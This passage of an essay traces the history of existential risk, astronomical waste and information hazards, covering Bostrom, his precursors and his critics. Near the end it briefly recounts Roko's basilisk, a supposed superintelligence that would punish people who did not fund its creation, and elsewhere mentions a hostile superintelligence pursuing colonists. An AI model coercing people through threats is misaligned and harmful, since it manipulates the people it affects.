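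Two more books came out soon after Bostrom's paper. Martin Rees, later president of the Royal Society, estimated in *Our Final Century* (2003) that civilisation had about a 50% chance of surviving to 2100. Richard Posner, an American judge, applied cost-benefit analysis to the subject in *Catastrophe* (2004). Either could have read Bostrom's paper, which had been online since 2001, so their books are weaker evidence than the earlier writers' work. But Rees was an astronomer and Posner an economic analyst of law, and it seems unlikely that either became interested in disasters because of a paper in a transhumanist journal.

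So four people surveyed threats to human survival at length within about eight years, which looks like a case of multiple discovery. In Salon's *We're all gonna die!* (2023), the philosopher and historian Émile Torres explains that for most of the Cold War scientists didn't believe that natural disasters could affect the whole planet. They changed their minds after the discovery, around 1990, of the crater left by the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. By then, nuclear winter and self-replicating nanobots were also concerns. A general survey of extinction risks therefore seems to have met Robert Merton's conditions for an inevitable discovery, which are enough accumulated knowledge and enough people paying attention.

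Several of these writers also classified threats. Leslie and Posner mainly grouped them by cause, separating natural disasters from man-made ones. Asimov's scheme is closer to Bostrom's, because he sorted catastrophes by how much they would destroy. His five classes run from the whole universe, through the solar system, the Earth and humanity, down to civilisation alone. In the last, people survive but go back to a primitive life for an indefinite time, which is more or less a crunch. But all of Asimov's catastrophes destroy something, so he has no equivalent of a shriek or a whimper, where technology keeps working perfectly and the future is still a terrible waste.

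The step from extinction to lost potential is harder to attribute because it involves two steps. The first is to see that extinction is worse than the deaths of everyone alive, since it also prevents all the lives that would have followed. Torres calls this a further-loss view. Schell held it in 1982, when he drew attention to the unborn generations that a nuclear war would prevent from existing. Carl Sagan and Derek Parfit made the same point soon afterwards. Leslie devoted a chapter to why human history is worth prolonging, and Rees wrote that events on Earth this century might decide whether the cosmos fills with complex life or stays empty.

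The second step is to notice that a civilisation can lose its long-term potential without dying out, and to classify such losses with extinction. None of the surveys before Bostrom's clearly did this.

| Author | Extinction | Classification | Extinction as a lost future | Survivors with no future in the same category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov, 1979 | Yes | By how much is destroyed | Barely | Partly (collapse only) |
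| Schell, 1982 | Nuclear war only | No | Yes | No |
| Leslie, 1996 | Yes | By cause | Yes | No |
| Joy, 2000 | Three technologies | No | Barely | No |
| Bostrom, 2002 | Yes | By outcome | Yes | Yes |
| Rees, 2003 | Yes | Informal | Yes, briefly | No |
| Posner, 2004 | Yes | By cause | Barely | No |

Leslie was the nearest rival. He had stated the general idea of extinction risk and argued that it mattered, and he was still working on it when Bostrom's paper appeared. Bostrom calls Leslie's book excellent and refers readers to it for more detail on some of the bangs. He doesn't cite Asimov or Schell, and there is no sign that he built on their work.

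Bostrom came up with the name "existential risk". The theatre critic Kenneth Tynan had coined "omnicide", for killing everyone, in 1959, but that word doesn't cover asteroids or permanent stagnation. "Existential" was not an inevitable choice. *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk* criticizes the field for never discussing what the word means, or what it has to do with existentialist philosophy. Someone else would probably have written about "extinction risks" or "global catastrophic risks", and the first name would have made it harder to include risks other than extinction.

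### Where the historians disagree

Two historians date the idea of human extinction differently. Moynihan (2020), in *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction*, traces it to the Enlightenment. Speculation about extinction as a natural possibility began in the 1750s, and in the 1770s Baron d'Holbach wrote that our species would disappear irreversibly if the Earth were destroyed. In the Salon essay, Torres dates it to the 19th century, when Christianity was losing influence among educated people and the second law of thermodynamics gave them a scientific reason to expect extinction. The dates differ partly because Moynihan looks for the first people to express the idea, while Torres asks when many people could take it seriously.

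Their disagreement about lost potential matters more here. Moynihan finds the first notions of humanity's long-term potential in Condorcet in the 1790s. He credits the biologist J. B. S. Haldane and the physicist J. D. Bernal with the first coherent synthesis of long-term potential, existential risk and space settlement, in about 1930. Haldane also pointed out that if civilisation collapsed, the survivors might never rebuild it, an outcome Bostrom would classify as a "crunch" some seventy years later. In his timeline's entry for 2002, Moynihan credits Bostrom only with introducing the term "existential risk". Beard and Torres, by contrast, date the whole field to Bostrom's paper and describe its emphasis on potential as novel. They think earlier writers concentrated on extinction and the collapse of civilisation.

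Moynihan's and Torres's positions may both seem surprising given their sympathies. *Elites Against Extinction*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, calls Moynihan FHI's "informal in-house historian" and objects that his 424-page book on the subject never mentions eugenics. Yet his account makes Bostrom, FHI's director, look less original. Torres, one of Bostrom's fiercest critics, gives him more credit. This is easier to understand, since a critic who thinks transhumanism distorted the field has a reason to say that a transhumanist founded it.

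Moynihan seems to be right about who had the thought first. But Haldane and Bernal didn't produce a definition that others could apply, and the people who surveyed extinction in the 1980s and 1990s mostly didn't use their synthesis. The transhumanists were an exception, because they regarded both men as forerunners. So if the second step was going to happen again around 2000, it would most likely have happened on the kind of mailing list where Bostrom announced his paper. A philosopher like Leslie, who had the first step and five more years to think about it, seems a less likely source.

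### What changed while FHI existed

FHI researchers offered two further definitions after Bostrom's 2013 paper. In 2015 Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of most expected value. This helps with cases where the damage is probably permanent but might not be. Suppose a tyranny takes over the world and has a 1% chance of ever falling. On Bostrom's definition, it is unclear whether the takeover was an existential catastrophe, because if the tyranny does fall, humanity's potential was never permanently lost. On the newer definition, the takeover was a catastrophe as soon as it happened, because it removed about 99% of the expected value. However, the newer definition is even harder to apply without knowing what is valuable.

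Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) instead simplified the idea. It defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, with three main outcomes: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a dystopia from which nobody escapes. Readers no longer had to learn about posthumanity or technological maturity first. Ord estimated the total risk over the next century at one in six, and the risk from AI at one in ten.

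Later definitions did not replace the original. Beard and Torres call the 2002 wording perhaps the most canonical definition to date, and *Democratising Risk* describes the versions based on expected value as more abstract but very similar. FHI therefore added little to the concept, though *The Precipice* brought it to a much larger audience.

### The three counterfactuals

The original idea would have existed without FHI, and the institute did not make it appear any sooner. Bostrom would probably have fixed the classification eventually wherever he worked, since the faults were in his own paper and he kept returning to the subject. The 2015 definition might not exist, which would be a minor loss. The most serious doubt is about *The Precipice*. Ord might have written a similar book in an ordinary philosophy post, but he would have had less time for it and fewer colleagues who knew about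 engineered viruses and AI.

A world without Bostrom would have lost more, though less than his fame suggests. It would still have had Leslie's broad survey of extinction risks in 1996, and others by 2004. It would probably have taken longer to get a single category for extinction and every other permanent loss of humanity's future. Ten years longer seems a reasonable guess, because the transhumanists already had most of the ideas, but it could easily have been five or twenty. In the meantime people would have used a narrower idea. This would have mattered little for work on asteroids or pandemics, where extinction is the main fear anyway, but more for work on permanent tyranny or on machines that keep humanity alive in a world nobody would have chosen. Bostrom thought shrieks had a substantial probability, and without his category they would have looked like a separate subject.

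Bostrom wrote the 2002 paper at Yale, so it would have been identical if the same people had worked without an Oxford affiliation. Even Yale seems to have contributed little beyond a salary and some conversations. The idea did not depend on Oxford, though an affiliation there may have helped the later versions find readers.

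## Astronomical waste

In his paper on existential risks, Bostrom gave the size of the future as one of several reasons to take them seriously. In *Astronomical Waste*, a seven-page paper in the journal *Utilitas*, he tried to estimate that size. The paper's two main claims seem to conflict. Bostrom estimates that humanity loses an enormous number of possible lives for every second it delays settling space, but he argues that utilitarians, who want as much total wellbeing as possible, should care very little about the delay.

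### Counting the lives

Stars constantly release energy that a technologically advanced civilisation could use to keep people alive and happy. Energy that nobody captures is gone for good, so each year of delay loses the lives that year's energy could have supported.

To estimate how many, Bostrom looks only at the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and relies on rough figures:

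- The supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars.
- Computers built around a single star, using advanced nanotechnology, could perform about 10⁴² operations per second.
- A human brain performs at most about 10¹⁷ operations per second, so a computer that fast could run a human mind.

Multiplying the number of stars by the computing power of each gives 10⁵⁵ operations per second, enough for 10³⁸ minds at once. If each mind lives for a hundred years, a century's delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives. A century has about 3 billion seconds, so that is 3 × 10²⁸ lives a second, or roughly 10²⁹ rounded up.

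This assumes that a simulated person would be conscious and would matter as much as anyone else. For readers who doubt it, Bostrom repeats the calculation with only biological people. If 10 billion of them could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³, and each second of delay would lose over 10¹³ lives, thousands of times Earth's present population. The loss would be large even if these figures were badly wrong. If people could live around only one star in a million, it would still be about 30 million lives a second.

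### Why hurrying is the wrong lesson

Bostrom concludes that humanity should not develop technology as fast as it can, although the argument up to this point suggests that it should. The one fact he adds to reach this conclusion is that galaxies last for billions of years.

If humanity could use the supercluster for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would waste 1% of that time. An existential disaster would waste all of it, so lowering the chance of one by a percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years, and probably more, since a billion years is a low estimate.

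The delays people can cause are more like years or decades than 10 million years. Suppose that slowing down a dangerous technology would postpone settlement by fifty years but cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 19.9%. The delay would waste one part in 20 million of the future, while the extra safety would gain one part in a thousand, at least 20,000 times as much.

Lives are lost to delay and disaster at the same rate, so the choice between them is the same whether that rate is 10²⁹ a second or ten. The size of the numbers does matter when utilitarians compare existential risk with something else, such as malaria. Even a tiny chance of saving 10³⁸ lives a century then outweighs everything else, which is why Bostrom tells utilitarians that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

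Bostrom also addresses utilitarians who care only about people who already exist or will exist anyway. For them, it is no loss if extra people never come into existence. But technology that arrived soon enough might let people alive today live far longer, so these utilitarians have reason to want it to be both safe and quick. Bostrom calls this a modified version of his conclusion, and the modification is quite big because it makes speed a priority again.

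### An astronomer in Belgrade

The paper's opening estimate of lost lives came from Milan Ćirković, who worked at the Astronomical Observatory in Belgrade. Ćirković (2002), in *Cosmological Forecast and Its Practical Significance*, imagines a civilisation whose astronomers believe that it has unlimited time and energy, until they discover that the expansion of their universe is accelerating, as human astronomers had a few years earlier. Distant galaxies will become permanently unreachable, and the civilisation can't survive for ever by slowing its life down as the universe cools. If it wants as much conscious experience as possible, it should start settling other galaxies early.

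*Forecast for the Next Eon*, a longer version of the paper, gives Ćirković's calculation. In a century, the supercluster's stars radiate enough energy to process about 5 × 10⁷⁰ bits at the temperature of deep space. Ćirković assumes that a future civilisation could use a tenth of that energy, then divides by 10²³ bits, the physicist Freeman Dyson's figure for the complexity of a human being. The result is 5 × 10⁴⁶ lives lost per century of delay.

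The last step seems to contain a slip. Dyson got 10²³ bits from the heat a human body gives off in about one second, so dividing by that number yields seconds of human experience, not whole lives. Correcting for this leaves a little over 10³⁷ lives, which happens to be fairly close to Bostrom's 10³⁸. Bostrom didn't raise this problem, but he thought the method was too optimistic for a lower bound because no known technology could use starlight so efficiently, so he counted stars and computers instead.

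The two papers came out of the same conversation, so they are not a case of multiple discovery. Ćirković thanks Bostrom for discussions from which the manuscript "enormously benefited", and he measures a civilisation's success in "observer-moments", a unit he takes from Bostrom's work on probability. He also cites the paper on existential risks. Bostrom thanks Ćirković for comments. Both drew on Robert Bradbury, who had written about computers the size of a solar system. Ćirković thanks him for advice, and Bostrom cites his manuscript. Bostrom and Ćirković had also published a paper on cosmology together in 2000.

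They also published their estimates together, in an online symposium on "practical cosmology" that the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* held in June 2002. The journal's editor, Walker, announced the first two papers, Ćirković's and then Bostrom's, on 1 June in *Practical Cosmology Symposium* (2002). Four more had joined them by the time of Walker's *Practical Cosmology* (2002), two weeks later. The titles of three of these mention the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens in such a large and old universe.

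Members of the Extropians mailing list commented on the papers. One pointed out that discussions of the Fermi paradox are usually about our own galaxy, while Bostrom's paper assumed that a whole supercluster was empty. On 11 June Bostrom replied that the supercluster was big enough to make his point, and that some people thought more distant regions were more likely to be inhabited already. A footnote in the *Utilitas* version makes much the same defence, so the discussion may have improved the paper slightly.

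Bostrom signed the reply from Yale's philosophy department, so a paper with the same title and subtitle as the *Utilitas* version was online while he was still there. The *Utilitas* version alone makes astronomical waste look like an idea he had at Oxford. The messages from June 2002 don't show whether the online version put safety before speed. It probably did, since maxipok, his rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential disaster, was already in his earlier paper.

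### What Ćirković missed

Ćirković had an estimate and a reason to think it mattered, but he drew the wrong conclusion from it. He warns that an "overly conservative approach" to technology and settlement might lose a substantial fraction of all the experience humanity could ever have. He never works out that fraction, and his own figures don't support the claim. A century out of a billion years is one part in 10 million, however many lives it contains.

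Ćirković discusses existential risk only as a correction to the estimate. A civilisation that hasn't spread into space is easier to destroy, so it might not survive the delay. He therefore multiplies the number of observers at each time by a risk function. He concludes that the true loss from delay must be even higher than 5 × 10⁴⁶ lives a century, so he treats existential risk as another reason to expand into space quickly.

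This view has some merit, because if settling space is the best protection against extinction, moving quickly is partly a way to stay safe. But it leaves out the possibility that the technology needed to settle space could itself cause the disaster. Bostrom had put misuse of nanotechnology at the top of his list of "bangs", or sudden extinction disasters.

### Extinction and the unborn

The philosophical half of Bostrom's argument, that extinction is so bad mainly because of all the people who would never live, was about twenty years old by then. In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, the astronomer Carl Sagan (1983) estimated how many people that would be. He supposed that the population stayed constant, that people lived for about a hundred years and that humanity lasted ten million years, which is typical for a successful species. On those assumptions, some 500 trillion people are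 still to come, so a nuclear war that killed everyone would be about a million times worse than one that killed hundreds of millions. This is the same kind of calculation as Bostrom's, except that it assumes everyone stays on Earth.

Derek Parfit, an Oxford philosopher, made the point more famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). According to the EA Forum's *Derek Parfit*, he compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills 100%. Most people think the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thinks the difference between the two wars is greater, because only the second prevents all future generations from being born.

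Jefferson McMahan, a disciple of Parfit's, came closer to Bostrom's conclusion in his 1986 essay *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*. He argues that the United States should give up its nuclear weapons rather than carry on as it was. He admits that this would make Soviet domination of the world more likely. But it would also make nuclear war less likely, and he thinks the exchange is worthwhile as long as the first probability doesn't rise by much more than the second falls. Soviet domination "could not be expected to last forever", whereas extinction would. Bostrom's argument has the same structure, with a delay in settling space in place of Soviet rule.

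McMahan also defends a claim that Bostrom mostly takes for granted, that it matters whether possible people ever get to live. He says it would be wrong to create someone whose life would be so miserable that it was worse than nothing, and the best explanation is that this would harm that person. If being created can harm someone whose life is terrible, it must also benefit someone whose life is good. Since we have some moral reason to benefit people, we have some reason to create happy people.

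McMahan then notices an awkward consequence. Suppose humanity could populate a second planet and double the number of future people. Failing to do so would deny life to about as many people as extinction would, so by this reasoning it should be just as bad, which hardly anyone believes. McMahan replies that extinction would also take much of the meaning from living people's projects and end the development of human culture, while failing to populate a second planet would do neither.

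Bostrom's calculation roughly amounts to accepting the awkward consequence and applying it to 10¹³ stars. McMahan also puts survival ahead of expansion, but his argument doesn't depend on large numbers. It might persuade people who think it absurd to mourn colonists who never existed.

Economists weren't far off either. Five years after McMahan's essay, Ng (1991), in *Should we be very cautious or extremely cautious*, asked how careful we should be with things like nuclear power and genetic engineering if they reduce our chances of survival. He thought the answer depended on whether expected future welfare was finite or infinite. If it is infinite, even a tiny change in the probability of survival is worth an infinite amount, and the usual way of weighing costs against benefits breaks down. Ng thought it was probably finite, but that humans might transform themselves through genetic engineering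 and make it tremendously large. (Bostrom mentions the infinite case in a footnote and sets it aside.)

| Author | What might be lost | How much | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagan, 1983 | Future generations on Earth | 500 trillion lives | Prevent nuclear war |
| Parfit, 1984 | All future generations | Most of the people who could ever live | Treat extinction as far worse than near-extinction |
| McMahan, 1986 | Future generations, or a second planet | An "enormous number" of people | Risk Soviet domination to make nuclear war less likely |
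| Ng, 1991 | Future welfare | Tremendous but finite | Be very careful with risky technology |
| Ćirković, 2002 | Time in which to settle space | 5 × 10⁴⁶ lives per century | Start soon |
| Bostrom, 2003 | Time, or everything | 10³⁸ lives per century | Put safety before speed |

The philosophers had compared extinction with lesser wars and with foreign rule, and Ćirković had compared a late start on settling space with an early one. That left Bostrom to compare settling space late with never settling it. After that comparison, the only thing left to do is divide 10 million by a billion. The step is very easy, but the people best placed to take it were transhumanists, who mostly wanted technology to arrive sooner. Bostrom gave them a reason, in terms they already accepted, to want it to be safe first.

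Bostrom seems to have come to the subject through writers like Drexler and Bradbury. The published paper's fifteen notes cite both of them, along with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, but not Sagan, Parfit, McMahan or Ng. One note does repeat Parfit's observation, which McMahan also credits to him, that our actions change which people will be conceived, and so can hardly make distant generations worse off than they would otherwise have been. So Bostrom clearly knew at least the best-known argument in this literature. He may also have learned some of it from John Broome, the Oxford philosopher whom Ng thanked in 1991 and Bostrom thanked in 2003.

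### How the name drifted

The name "astronomical waste" fits only the first half of the paper. Bostrom used it for the loss caused by delay, which he then showed to be almost negligible compared with the loss caused by disaster. Readers who accepted his conclusion had little use for the term's original meaning, so they began to apply it to the disaster.

The EA Forum's entry on "astronomical waste" lists examples of its use. The researcher Carl Shulman wrote in 2012 of the astronomical waste that would result if an asteroid suddenly made humanity extinct, and another writer said in 2019 that extinction itself would be an astronomical waste. LessWrong defines the term as covering the opportunities we lose "by not colonizing the universe", which could mean either colonizing it late or never colonizing it. The EA Forum entry suggests keeping the original meaning and using "astronomical stakes"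 for the larger loss, a phrase Bostrom had used as the title of a talk in 2015.

The numbers people quote have also changed. Bostrom and two colleagues later estimated that the stars within reach could support about 10³⁵ biological lives or 10⁵⁸ digital ones, figures the EA Forum also reports. These are totals for the whole future, so they can't be compared directly with the original paper's 10³⁸, which is a loss per century.

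A phrase that originally meant "every second counts" is an odd label for the view that a few centuries hardly matter, and it could mislead people who don't remember the second half of the argument. The EA Forum entry illustrates how little delay matters. The universe is more than 10 billion years old, so it would be surprising if it were losing more than about one part in 10 billion of its value each year. A decade's delay would then lose about a billionth of what humanity could achieve, while a 0.1% risk of disaster would mean an expected loss of a thousandth, which is a million times as much.

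### Is the conclusion right?

Recent critics have attacked both parts of Bostrom's advice: that reducing existential risk is enormously valuable, and that nothing else comes close.

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, challenges the first part. He starts with a simple model in which every century is equally valuable and carries the same risk of extinction. If the risk is 20% per century, the expected future is worth only four centuries like this one, whereas at 0.1% it is worth nearly a thousand. In the 20% case, cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, raises the chance of surviving it by two percentage points. Surviving is worth five centuries (this one and an expected four after it), so the cut is worth a tenth of a century. If the risk had been 2%, surviving would be worth fifty centuries, but cutting the risk by a tenth would raise the chance of survival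 by only 0.2 percentage points, so the cut would again be worth a tenth of a century.

In this model, even eliminating this century's risk is worth no more than one extra century. Reducing risk is worth more if value grows over time, but the increase is smallest for pessimists, who think the risk is high. If value grows with the square of time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth nearly 50,000 centuries when the risk is 0.2% per century, but only 4.5 centuries when it is 20%.

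Thorstad's model greatly changes the trade-off between safety and delay. If the risk stays at 20% per century until humanity settles space, waiting five years adds a risk of about 1% that it never will. One percentage point of extra safety today is then worth a delay of around five years, rather than 10 million. Ćirković's impatience would then be much easier to defend.

Bostrom's figure therefore depends on risk falling to a very low level and staying there for a very long time. Thorstad uses the name "time of perils" hypothesis for the view that risk is high now but will soon drop, and he doesn't think the evidence for it is good. Settling space would probably help, because no asteroid or plague could reach every colony at once, but it might not help against a hostile superintelligence that could follow the colonists. The hypothesis is hard to settle by reasoning alone, but if it is false,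 the astronomical waste argument is certainly much weaker, because hardly any of those 10³⁸ lives per century would ever have happened.

The other challenge comes from Forethought, a research organisation. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) accepts that the long-term future matters enormously, but denies that people who care about it should focus only on reducing existential risk. The problem is again that maxipok treats all okay outcomes alike. In one of the paper's examples, a world government would reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but make the future permanently 5% worse. Someone following maxipok would choose this government, although it lowers the expected value from 99% of a full future to 95%.

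Bostrom could reply that most futures are either close to the best or nearly worthless, with few in between. The Forethought paper considers several reasons for this view and finds none convincing. For example, if different groups divided up the galaxies, some might use their share well while others wasted theirs. The paper also argues that decisions this century about AI, the rights of digital minds and who owns space could become permanent without being catastrophes.

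This objection is much less damaging to the idea than Thorstad's. It assumes the future is very large and changes only what people should do about it. A permanent loss of 5% would hardly be worth worrying about more than extinction unless the future were very long and very large.

### What would be missing

The idea of astronomical waste would be the same without FHI, because Bostrom put it online three years before the institute opened. Later estimates of how many people the future could hold might have differed or never been made, but nobody's decisions depend on whether the number is 10³⁵ or 10³⁶.

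Someone could still have reached the main conclusion without Bostrom. Anyone who had read Parfit or Sagan could see that extinction would prevent a vast number of lives, and it is easy to extend Sagan's calculation to other stars. Ćirković might well have published some estimate of the loss from delay, since his calculation needed only astronomy and Dyson's figure, but it would probably have been an argument for going faster. Someone else would have had to compare delay with disaster, perhaps a transhumanist who read moral philosophy or a student of Parfit's who took space travel seriously. It seems reasonable to guess that this would have happened five to ten years later, although there is little to base that on. The phrase "astronomical waste" might never have appeared.

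An Oxford affiliation wasn't necessary either, since the first version came from Yale and an online transhumanist symposium. Broome and Crisp, the Oxford philosophers who commented on the published version, may have prompted the discussion of utilitarians who care only about existing people, the part most likely to interest moral philosophers. Without them, the paper might have stayed on the transhumanist website next to Ćirković's. The argument would have been nearly as good there, but far fewer philosophers would have come across it.

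## Information hazards

The concepts of existential risk and astronomical waste are both older than FHI, but Bostrom wrote his paper on information hazards while running the institute. The earliest known draft, which was online by December 2009, has FHI's name on its title page.

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2009) catalogues the ways true information can do harm, and its table lists 33 named types. Bostrom observes that we keep voters anonymous, hide some evidence from juries and don't tell people in a drug trial who is getting the placebo, even though nearly everyone thinks knowledge is a good thing.

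### What the definition covers

The definition covers only the risk of harm from true information, so a false report that a dangerous drug is safe is not an information hazard, even if it leads to deaths. Neither is a command, such as a dictator's order to invade a country.

Harm from true information can be hard to separate from harm caused by false beliefs. Bostrom imagines Bob, who obeys everything in a certain scripture but doesn't know that it tells him to drink sea water. If someone shows Bob the passage, he learns something true about the scripture, but he drinks the water and falls ill because he already believes something false.

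Under this definition, information can be a hazard even if it does more good than harm. When the police learn where a burglar lives, the burglar faces an information hazard, though everyone else is better off. So calling something an information hazard doesn't imply that anybody should suppress it. Bostrom thinks the best response is often to do nothing, because information usually has benefits too and ignorance can also be dangerous. Sometimes the best response is to provide more information, as when an incomplete account misleads people. He also quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who warned that people with access to secrets use them for personal advancement.

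Bostrom ends the paper by describing two opposite policies, steering research away from dangerous subjects and defending free inquiry without exceptions, but he doesn't choose between them. He points out that the best argument for the second may itself rest on an information hazard, since visible exceptions could weaken the habit of telling the truth.

### The two halves of the typology

The first half of the typology sorts hazards by how the information spreads. Most of these examples are Bostrom's:

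| Mode | What spreads | Everyday example | Serious example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Specific details | The code for a burglar alarm | The genome of a lethal virus |
| Idea | A general idea without the details | A child hears that crayons work on walls | Nuclear fission could power a bomb |
| Attention | A reminder of something already public | A ban turns a dull memoir into a bestseller | Debate about defence against viruses steers attackers towards them |
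| Template | An example to copy | A firm copies how its rival organises work | One government copies another's mass surveillance |
| Signalling | Something about the sender | A scholar looks like a crank for choosing an odd topic | Able researchers all avoid an important topic |
| Evocation | A vivid presentation | A gory story puts someone off dinner | A loving description of a wine tempts a recovering alcoholic |

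The second half sorts them by the harm they do:

| Kind of harm | Everyday example | Serious example |
|---|---|---|
| From enemies and competitors | A rival for a job knows more and gets it | An enemy copies a new weapon |
| To social organisation and markets | A guest mentions a smell that everyone was politely ignoring | Buyers of health insurance learn their genetic risks, insurers don't, and the market collapses |
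| Through irrationality and error | A jingle gets stuck in your head | Reports of a suicide lead to copycat suicides |
| To valuable states and activities | Someone gives away a football score | A dying mother learns that her son has been killed in a war |
| Through information technology | An email goes to a whole address book by mistake | Corrupted software disrupts the financial system |
| From new technology | A new tool makes fraud easier | Nuclear physics leads to the atomic bomb |

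Every hazard can be classified in both tables. A virus's genome is a data hazard by mode, and its effect might make it a hazard from enemies, new technology or both.

Some entries are far from obvious. In one of Bostrom's examples, people do better because they know less. Hundreds of fans are driving to the Glastonbury festival and reach a junction where vandals have wrecked the signs. Each driver's hunch has a two in three chance of being right. If the first two cars turn the wrong way, the third driver will reasonably follow them rather than a private hunch, and so will everyone behind. Bostrom puts the chance that every fan gets lost at one in nine. The chance that nearly every fan does is higher, about one in five, because the first few cars may disagree before a wrong majority forms. In thick fog the drivers can't see which way the others turn, so each follows a hunch and about two thirds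 arrive. The festival then starts, and the rest get there by following the music.

The modes are probably the more useful half, because an author can check them before publishing. A biologist who leaves the methods out of a paper has dealt with the data hazard, but readers still learn that the work can be done. The list of harms is somewhat disorganised. Role models appear in both halves, embarrassment has a separate row labelled "mixed", and the technology section includes an "artificial intelligence hazard", in which the danger comes mainly from how intelligent a program is. That stretches the definition, since such a program could do damage without anyone learning anything.

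### From draft to journal

*Information Hazards* came out two years later in the *Review of Contemporary Philosophy*, almost unchanged (Bostrom, 2011). Bostrom moved the summary table from the end to near the beginning, and the title page no longer listed FHI, only the philosophy faculty and the Oxford Martin School (the new name for the school founded with James Martin's gift).

The draft's acknowledgements listed Ord, Sandberg and two American economists, Robin Hanson and Tyler Cowen. Stuart Armstrong, Tom Douglas and Prince Constantijn of the Netherlands were added later. Armstrong and Douglas would both soon write about the unilateralist's curse.

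Both versions have about seventy references, ranging from Nietzsche to a medical paper on cartoons that set off epileptic seizures. Bostrom cites Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb, Bill Joy's article on giving up dangerous research and a chapter on biosecurity from a book he had edited. He doesn't cite the best-known disputes about publishing dangerous biology, or the economist who had proved that public information can leave everyone worse off.

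### Secrets of physicists and biologists

Scientists were practising this kind of restraint seventy years before the paper. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and early in 1939 he tried to persuade colleagues in several countries to keep quiet about their results on uranium. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, which made everyone else's restraint useless. By 1940, American journals were sending papers on fission to a committee that could hold them back. In 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that the Americans had stopped publishing on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin. Bostrom warns that hiding an idea may lead an adversary to infer that it is valuable.

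In 1979 the US government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a small magazine, from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had worked it out from public sources and interviews. The government won a temporary ban, then dropped the case when a newspaper printed much the same information. In Bostrom's terms, the case involved an attention hazard, because the pieces were already public and the danger came from putting them together.

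The 1975 Asilomar conference in California, where about 140 people met to agree on rules for splicing genes, is a weaker precedent for biologists confronting information hazards than people often claim. The participants feared that organisms would escape from the laboratory, not that dangerous knowledge would spread, and the organisers left biological weapons off the agenda.

The mousepox paper of 2001 is a much better precedent for the idea of information hazards. Australian researchers trying to make mice infertile had accidentally produced a virus that killed even some vaccinated mice, and critics asked whether publication would help someone do the same to smallpox. In 2003 a group of journal editors agreed that they should change or reject a paper if its potential harm outweighed its benefit. A 2004 report by the US National Research Council, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*,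 listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved review before anyone did or published them.

Biologists therefore had the general idea, at least for their own field, and had drawn practical conclusions from it. They called it "dual use", meaning research that can serve good or bad ends. They had no reason to develop a broader category that included both information about viruses and football scores.

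### An economist's case for ignorance

Jack Hirshleifer, an American economist, had a different part of the idea. In a 1971 article on the value of information, he showed that a true, free and public announcement can make everyone worse off.

Suppose one farmer's land yields 100 sacks of grain in a wet year and none in a dry year, and a neighbour's land does the opposite. Wet and dry years are equally likely. Before the weather is known, the two will gladly agree to share, so each is certain of 50 sacks. But if a perfect forecast comes out before they agree, the farmer with the good year ahead will refuse. So before the forecast, each farmer has an even chance of 100 sacks or nothing.

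The average is still 50, but people who dislike risk have lost something. If a farmer's welfare is the square root of the number of sacks, a certain 50 is worth about 7.1 and the gamble is worth only 5. That is the same as a certain 25 sacks, so each farmer would give up as many as 25 to prevent the forecast. (This assumes that the farmers can't use the forecast to plant something else.)

Bostrom calls this an "unveiling hazard" because it lifts a shared veil of ignorance. His account is a little less exact than Hirshleifer's. He says that if insurance only reduced uncertainty, a forecast that removed the uncertainty would do no harm, and he attributes the harm to the lost transfer from lucky people to unlucky ones. Hirshleifer's argument doesn't depend on fairness, because even purely selfish farmers would want to stop the forecast if they had to decide before hearing it.

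Bostrom didn't cite Jack Hirshleifer's article, though Hanson or Cowen may have mentioned it. The Hirshleifer in his bibliography is Jack's son David, who helped write the paper behind the Glastonbury example. Bostrom also cited George Akerlof on used cars, and Thomas Schelling, who had shown that ignorance can be an advantage in bargaining. For example, a blackmailer can't threaten someone who never gets the message. Economists thus knew that information could harm both the person who has it and everyone else, but they treated these as separate results and had no word for the whole class.

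### Basilisks

Fiction writers were more interested in information that hurts whoever takes it in. David Langford's short story "BLIT" (1988) is about computer-generated images that kill people who look at them, because the human brain can't process what they contain. Langford called the images basilisks, after the legendary reptile with a deadly glance.

The SCP Wiki put the idea of dangerous information into bureaucratic language. It is a collaborative fiction project about a secret organisation that locks up supernatural objects, and it launched in 2008, according to the encyclopedia entry *SCP Foundation*. Its *Glossary of Terms* explains that the organisation's files mark a passage as "expunged" when the information is itself dangerous, for example because it is a "memetic hazard". The site also uses "infohazard" as a tag.

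Bostrom knew the theme, though perhaps not these examples. His paper mentions the "motif of harmful sensation" in myth and literature, such as Medusa and the evil eye. It then gives a real case, a 1997 episode of *Pokémon* whose flashing lights sent 685 Japanese children to hospital.

In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence, though built to do good, might punish people who had known about existential risks and not given all their spare money to reducing them. The threat would work only on people who had thought of it, so reading the argument might put the reader in danger. Yudkowsky wrote an angry reply, deleted the post and banned the subject for several years. According to LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk*, most users rejected the argument, but the ban made it famous and left outsiders to explain it.

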